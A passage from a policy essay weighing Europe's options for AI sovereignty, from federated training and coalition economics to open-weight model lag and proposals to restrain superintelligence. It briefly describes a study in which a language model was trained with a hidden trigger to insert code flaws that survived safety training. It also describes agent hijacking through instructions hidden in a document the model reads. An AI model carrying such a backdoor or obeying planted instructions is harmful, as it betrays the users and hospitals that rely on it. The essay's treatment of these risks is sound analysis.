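A coalition would also have to decide where to train. Project Tapestry aims to avoid choosing a single site. Its organiser, the AI Alliance, is a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations in which IBM employees play a leading part. LeCun is its chief science adviser.

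Each site starts with the same copy of a model and trains it for a while on its own data. It then sends the resulting changes in the model's parameters to a central team, but keeps the data. The team checks the changes, combines them and sends everyone the improved model, and the cycle starts again. In the simplest version, the new model is the old one plus a weighted average of the changes:

W_new = W_old + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

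Here Δ₁ is the change from the first site and w₁ is its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50. Training in India raises it to 0.56, and training in Australia raises it to 0.52. If both sites count equally, the new value is 0.54. The computer does the same for every other parameter.

The sites exchange changes only occasionally because the files are large. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes is two terabytes. Sending it over a very fast connection of 100 gigabits per second would take almost three minutes, and returning the new model would take as long again. If a training step takes ten seconds, exchanging after every step would make training over 30 times slower, while exchanging after every 500 steps would add only about 6% to the training time.

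But waiting longer between exchanges also makes the result worse. In the first experiments of the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), which involved four sites in India, Australia and the United States, halving the number of exchanges made it about a third worse. The Indian site had better hardware than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and gained little from the Australian site's training. When one site lost its connection, the others kept training.

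Those experiments show that the method works between organisations with different owners, but at a small scale. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect began training a 10-billion-parameter model across distant sites in a similar way. Mistral Large 4 is 100 times larger. Tapestry aims to train a frontier-scale model from summer 2027 if it can find the chips and money. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) lists funding and governance among the unsolved problems.

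Keeping data in its home country does not fully protect it either. If the Ghent hospital trained a shared model on its patients' records, the records would stay in Belgium, but the model could memorise a rare case and reproduce it for a user in Delhi. Adding random noise to each site's changes to the model makes this less likely but also makes the model less accurate.

Tapestry's main political advantage is that each partner can keep its own version of the shared model, which nobody can take back if the organisers change their plans. This should make governments more willing to join, but it also makes leaving easier.

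### Why a private deal may look better

Suppose a joint project succeeds only if both Canada and Britain take part. Each country gains 10 points if the project succeeds and loses 4 by taking part, for a net gain of 6. A country that takes part alone loses 4. Either country can instead make a private deal with Washington, worth 3 points, or 5 if the other country is still in the project, because Washington would offer more to break it up. The numbers are illustrative, with Canada's result first.

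| | Britain joins | Britain makes a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Canada joins | 6, 6 | −4, 5 |
| Canada makes a deal | 5, −4 | 3, 3 |

Both countries do best if both join. But Canada should join only if it thinks Britain is at least 88% likely to stay, because being left alone would be so damaging. Britain faces the same choice, so each may take a deal with Washington mainly because it expects the other to. If Washington raised its offer from 5 to 7, even a country certain that its partner would stay would do better to take the deal.

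Leicht proposes making members commit most of their money in advance, with no refund if they leave. In the example, a deposit worth 3 points would cut the confidence Canada needs from 88% to 50%. Washington would also have to offer more than 9 points, instead of more than 6, to break up a project that both had joined. No government wants to be the first to pay, so the agreement should take effect only once enough governments have signed.

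If the project cannot do without any of its members, adding more increases the risk that a departure will end it. If each member independently has a 90% chance of staying, the chance that all of them stay is 73% with three members and 53% with six. This supports Leicht's small founding group. However, the EU counts as one member only if its governments agree, which they struggled to do over Pax Silica.

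Contributions other than money are harder to enforce. A government could promise a million chip-hours and provide them on ten-year-old chips, or keep its best researchers and data for a national company. Brookings proposes that members receive access in proportion to what they contribute and lose it if they stop contributing. This works for a service that runs on shared machines, but not for a model that the departing member has already copied.

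### Who controls the finished model?

If the EU, Canada and Australia contributed in proportion to GDP, the EU would provide about five sixths of the money. It could then overrule the other two on everything if votes were proportional to contributions. If each member had one vote instead, Canada and Australia could together decide how to spend mostly European money. Brookings recommends requiring a supermajority for major decisions, but this would protect the smaller members only if the threshold were higher than the EU's share of the votes.

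The members would soon disagree about how to use and share the model. Australia's navy might want it to help select targets, while another member's parliament might forbid this. Canada might want to publish the parameters, and France might want Mistral to sell access to them. The blueprint leaves the founders to choose between licensing the model, running it centrally and publishing it. Publishing would end most arguments about access, but a country that had paid nothing would get the same model as one that had paid $50 billion.

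Shared control does have one advantage for customers. The blueprint points out that cutting somebody off would be harder if governments with different interests had to agree on it. A single government can act alone, as in June 2026, when the order required only a letter from a minister.

### The case for choosing a superpower

Chatham House considers deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent choice for many middle powers. An aligned country gets the best models quickly, without paying to develop them or managing a difficult coalition. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates, which offered capital and energy and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of large data centres. The Emirates gave up technological independence but received access to advanced models and substantial infrastructure.

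According to *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, the US administration also presents its AI export programme as a way for partners to have American infrastructure in their own countries and under their own authority, rather than only access to services running in America. For a government with few engineers and an urgent security threat, accepting this offer may well be better than waiting until 2030 for a joint model.

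Chatham House acknowledges that a junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change, may have to accept the superpower's rules, and loses access to the rival's technology. It therefore recommends "informed dependence", which means having a written agreement that states when either side may suspend access, and enough domestic expertise to test foreign systems and leave if necessary.

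The first part of that advice is difficult to follow. The June order also covered Emirati citizens, and the EU has asked for guaranteed access but has not received it. Alignment with China would be even harder for European members of NATO, and China is preparing its own AI export controls.

The case for alignment is strongest for small countries acting alone. At half a percent of GDP, Belgium's share of Leicht's project would be about €3 billion a year. For far less, it could sign whatever access agreement Washington will offer, pay for tested fallbacks in its hospitals and contribute to a joint European laboratory. It would still be exposed if Washington withheld a model that had no substitute.

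## Is reaching the frontier the right goal?

For most uses of AI in Europe, a model that is several months old is good enough. Europe would probably gain more from helping businesses and public services use such models well than from owning the best one. The main exceptions are cyber defence, intelligence, some military systems and competitive research, where Europe needs frontier models but may not have to build them. A European frontier developer could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending largely on how its rivals reacted and what it published.

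### Using other people's models

In 2024 only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI, so most of the possible gains from adoption were still ahead. *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that Europe should concentrate on these gains because a lead in developing models does not last. Computing becomes more efficient, and followers can train their models on the answers of a leader's model (distillation). The paper also considers a developer's nationality less important than the rules it follows, since European companies can also act against European values. It recommends limiting public investment in computing and cloud capacity to what the economy needs to keep working during a disruption.

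This would cost far less than a frontier project, but both arguments for it have gaps. Individual models soon lose their lead, but every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Rules can punish a supplier for misusing patients' data, but they can't make it supply a model that its own government has told it to withdraw. The US government told a supplier to do this four months after Bruegel published its article.

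Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* compares Europe today with Germany and the United States in the 19th century, when Britain had the leading technology. Like them, Europe has a large market, educated workers and strong industries that can apply an invention made elsewhere. The comparison is encouraging, but it is weaker for European companies that rent AI models, because they have nothing to copy if the provider switches the model off. A German mill owner who bought a British machine could keep it and copy it. Britain banned exports of much of its textile machinery until 1843, but smugglers and emigrating mechanics got round the ban.

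Adoption also needs organisation. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes that Britain and Canada buy AI together, accept each other's tests, try out military systems in joint exercises and exchange specialists. It argues that a model close to the frontier is enough for nearly all work in factories, hospitals and shipping. European countries could adopt these measures too, and a supplier that had passed one set of tests could then sell to all of them.

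### The envoy's industrial AI blueprint

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a blueprint that combines adoption with specialisation. He had planned a full report for March 2027 but decided AI was moving too fast to wait. In the blueprint, he accepts that Europe is far behind in developing AI but sees large gains in using it, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026).

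EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists six priority sectors: health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Snabe expects Europe to do well in them because AI that controls physical things needs engineering knowledge, good industrial data and places to use it. Four other initiatives cover AI models, governance, computing power and chips. The blueprint also asks for simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing.

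Snabe estimates that Europe has 12 to 18 months to act. The blueprint says that Europe has this long to create momentum and direction in industrial AI, which is much easier than catching up, so the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) is misleading. The window would close between November 2027 and May 2028, probably before the first gigafactory opens. If the deadline is right, Europe will have to meet it mostly with existing computing power and models.

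The deadline is a judgement, and there is reason to doubt it. Factories keep their machines for decades and change suppliers slowly, so a good European product could still find buyers in 2029. But the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that over 100 experts consulted by the EU's AI Office also thought the next one to two years could be decisive.

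One of the blueprint's targets is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute from under 5% to 15% by 2030. If the world total keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow 40-fold in four years, so Europe would need about 120 times its present capacity, or roughly 100 million H100-equivalents. That is more than ten times the computing power in Leicht's $500 billion proposal. At EuroHPC's conversion rate, it would take 14 million Vera Rubin chips, costing €700 billion at €50,000 each. Later chips will do more for the same money, and private investors would pay for most of them. American hyperscalers could provide much of the capacity by building in Europe, but meeting the target that way would not make Europe much less dependent.

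Europe also faces strong competition in industrial AI. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59% of the world total, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026). Uptake of Siemens's industrial AI agent has been fastest in China. Snabe is an unpaid adviser and suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the American company C3.ai, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. But he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which would probably gain from a European strategy built around industrial AI, and that is a reason to examine his optimism carefully.

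In *Magical thinking won't make Europe an AI power*, Caffarra objects that specialised models would still run on American clouds and operating systems. She thinks politicians like the industrial strategy because it lets them avoid a fight with American suppliers over who gets Europe's business. She is right about the dependence, though she chairs a foundation that campaigns for European digital infrastructure. If a BMW factory ran an excellent German model on Microsoft's servers, it would lose access to the model if Microsoft had to end the service. It would recover much faster than a factory that also rented its model, because BMW could move its own model to another data centre.

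The blueprint is not binding. The public can comment until 22 January 2027, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026), and the Commission plans to review progress in March.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A country without its own frontier models can rent American ones or download open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Researchers measure an open model's lag by finding the first closed model to reach the same score and comparing release dates. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It did about as well as a Claude model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute therefore put GLM-5.2's lag at four to seven months.

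The table compares this with estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

| Source | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
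| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The gap between open models and the frontier seems to move up and down without closing, although press reports often say that open models are catching up. Epoch AI estimated the general gap at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's new range. In spatial reasoning, which Epoch AI tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag is seven months. That test is closer than most to the work of a factory robot, so using older models may hurt European industry more than the general gap suggests.

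The true gaps may be larger. Developers can train a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* estimates that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Bugs at the companies that host open models can instead overstate the gap by making those models look worse than they are. All these estimates also leave out unreleased models.

A gap of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability. The average gap of four months corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

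### What does a few months' lag cost?

For ordinary work, the cost is small. Suppose that each year's new models save the Ghent hospital €60,000 more of its doctors' time than the previous year's. If the hospital is always L months behind, it loses

€60,000 × L / 12

every year. A six-month lag costs €30,000 a year, and this doesn't grow unless the lag or the pace of improvement does. The hospital gets every improvement in the end. An open model small enough for a consumer graphics card can match the frontier of a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's estimate from 2025, so the hospital may not even need a large server.

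Moving work to an older or smaller model has drawbacks that are easy to miss. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* describes using small models for legal research while a frontier model tests them and checks their answers. This saves money but leaves users partly dependent on the frontier model. The essay also warns that adapting a weaker model can take so much expert time that renting the best one is cheaper.

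A user's lag behind the frontier matters much more in a contest, because an opponent can exploit it. Attackers can download open models too. If those models trail the frontier by six or seven months in cyber capabilities, a defender who gets a frontier model on its release day has about that long to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. ENISA waited five months for a Mythos model. With that delay, it would have only one or two months.

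Defenders now have much less time to install security fixes than they used to. When a software maker publishes a fix in its source code, attackers can study it to find the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had done this for six releases of the Firefox browser, writing attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. A defender could use the same model to find such flaws, but has to protect every computer because an attacker needs only one that hasn't been updated.

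In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, was well below the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps are harder, so the gap in ability is larger than the difference in steps. A Chinese open model may be an adequate defence against criminals who use the same model, but a European military network that relied on one would be at a disadvantage against a state with a frontier model.

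Research lies between these extremes. A seismologist who analyses old earthquake data six months later than an American colleague has lost little, but a drug company that discovers a molecule six months after a competitor may find that the competitor has already applied for the patent. Working with older models would increasingly handicap an AI laboratory, particularly in a scenario that CFG's *AI Preparedness* calls Takeoff, in which AI systems automate AI research. CFG also describes a Plateau, in which progress slows and Europe narrows the gap. Following the leaders is a good strategy in a Plateau but a poor one in a Takeoff, and European governments have to choose a strategy before they know which scenario will occur.

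The AI Office's experts called non-frontier models "an imperfect substitute" for frontier ones. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, goes further, arguing that guaranteed access to the frontier is crucial. But it concentrates on securing access to foreign models, because a European frontier project would be so expensive. The Record reports that a Commission cybersecurity plan from July 2026 would set criteria for who gets access to frontier models in Europe and prepare measures in case a supplier or foreign government withdraws that access.

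### What running a Chinese model secures

If the Ghent hospital downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on its own server, neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off. Z.ai does not see the patients' records, provided the hospital blocks connections to outside services. The hospital can adapt the model to its own letters and keep the same version as long as it likes. As a fallback, this protects the hospital better than a contract with any foreign provider.

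The hospital has no such assurance about the next model. The essay *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China may consider limits of its own. China's proposed export controls could be used to impose them, though the draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, a hospital that was six months behind would be 18 months behind a year later. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically replaces one dependence with another. That is true, but the new dependence is milder, because a Chinese cut-off would leave the old model working and give Europe time to respond.

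The hospital also cannot be sure what is in the model file. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. Nobody has shown that a leading Chinese model contains such a backdoor, and an American or French developer could insert one too. Testing reduces the risk but does not remove it, so such a model is better suited to drafting discharge letters that a doctor reads than to controlling a power station. Chinese rules also require models to respect the government's political line, which matters more for a school than for a hospital.

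An outsider could also misuse the model by hiding an instruction in a referral letter, if the model reads these letters and can act on the hospital's computers. Security specialists call this agent hijacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open models, but its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI is part of the US government, and the US is China's main rival, but these results broadly match the British ones. Hijacking matters more to the hospital than weak safeguards, since its doctors are unlikely to ask for help with a bioweapon.

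Mistral's models avoid dependence on China but are weaker than the best Chinese ones. One reason to keep paying for European models anyway is to retain people who know how to build them. *EU AI*, an essay by two leaders of a European laboratory, argues that this know-how decays as soon as a team stops working and that no amount of computing power can restore it. The authors have an interest in saying this because they have a laboratory to fund, but the argument is plausible. Such a team would cost much less than reaching the frontier, and it could keep improving the last Chinese model Europe had downloaded.

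### Would another frontier developer make AI more dangerous?

Critics of a European frontier project worry about racing, in which developers test less because they fear a competitor will finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of such a race in 2016. Each team in the model chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. Adding teams makes a disaster more likely, particularly when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which has not been true of AI so far.

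A numerical example shows how much depends on the way other developers respond. Suppose five frontier developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster in a given year is then 9.6%.

| Situation | Chance of a disaster per year |
|---|---|
| Five developers, 2% each | 9.6% |
| A sixth joins and nothing else changes | 11.4% |
| A sixth joins and all six hurry (2.5% each) | 14.1% |
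| A sixth joins and its research makes all six safer (1.5% each) | 8.7% |

In this example, which uses invented percentages, the sixth developer's own mistakes matter less than its influence on the other five. The argument about racing therefore assumes that the leaders would notice a European competitor and speed up. They have little reason to react to EFAI, which could train a model about the size of Mistral's. They might well react to Leicht's project. But Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several Chinese companies already compete intensely, so a newcomer might not change much.

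Publishing a frontier model could also spread dangerous abilities. Users can remove the guardrails of an open-weight model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes, and this could give anyone powerful cyber and biological abilities. If a European laboratory published a frontier model, it would eliminate the six or seven months that cyber defenders now have. Publishing a model weaker than the Chinese ones already available would add very little danger. A public laboratory that reached the frontier would therefore have to give up some of the openness that helped to justify it.

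### Could a public laboratory make AI safer?

Supporters reply that a public laboratory could study safety without having to release a product every few months, and could test foreign models before European hospitals and armies relied on them. CFG also wants Europe to develop ways to check that others keep an agreement, such as tracking chips and keeping computer logs that nobody can secretly alter. A country that can do this has something to offer in negotiations between the United States and China, which do not trust each other.

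These are good reasons to pay for safety research, but they support building a frontier model only if researchers cannot do the work without one. AISI has become one of the world's leading testers of AI without building a frontier model. It relies on developers for access, though, and reportedly did not get it for Mythos 5.1. Researchers can also study open-weight models freely, but these are several months behind the frontier. The case for building therefore assumes that developers will not give outsiders enough access and that the most important dangers appear only in the newest models. If European law could make access for testers a condition of selling in Europe, that would solve much of the access problem for far less money, though some developers might delay their European releases.

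A publicly owned project could also face pressure to hurry, although supporters assume it would not. In 1986 NASA, a public agency, launched the space shuttle Challenger despite engineers' warnings that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA had no shareholders, but it had a launch schedule to keep and politicians to satisfy. Ministers who had spent $500 billion on a model would similarly want it working before the next election.

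A country can sometimes influence how a technology is governed without having it. Ireland, which has never had nuclear weapons, began the UN initiative that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But the nuclear powers shaped that treaty to suit themselves, and countries without frontier models could expect those with them to do the same with AI rules.

### Slowing down or preventing superintelligence

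Leaders of American AI companies have begun to ask for a slower pace. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for one in September 2026, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would be writing rules to protect themselves. Expensive requirements could keep newcomers out, including European ones.

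A slowdown would help developers who are behind. If American developers waited 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers did not, a six-month gap would shrink to three or four months, so American companies may not agree to wait unless China does. A European frontier project that stayed outside the rules would give American companies another reason to refuse. A project that accepted the rules from the beginning could make the rules easier to defend in Washington.

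A more radical proposal is for middle powers to try to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, instead of trying to build it. Its supporters argue that middle powers cannot win the race, and that if they ally with a superpower, they can only hope it will keep control of its AI and respect their independence afterwards. Under the proposal, middle powers would sign a binding agreement that the United States and China would not have to join at first.

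Members would submit to a system of inspection, stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside it, and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

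Few countries needed those chemicals from outsiders, whereas European companies use American AI every day. The Ghent hospital could lose its rented model because of a Belgian order instead of an American one. A threat to isolate the United States would also be hard to believe, because the EU relies on it for defence and sold it over €500 billion of goods in 2024. Washington could offer individual members private deals to stay out, as it could with a joint frontier project.

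The plan makes sense only if superintelligence is likely to come soon and be catastrophic, because a lesser danger would not justify it. If so, its supporters can fairly say that a European frontier model would not help much, since Europe would suffer from a disaster whoever caused it. European governments would need much less courage for a milder version, in which they would support American and Chinese limits, offer to inspect compliance and promise to accept the same limits on their own developers.
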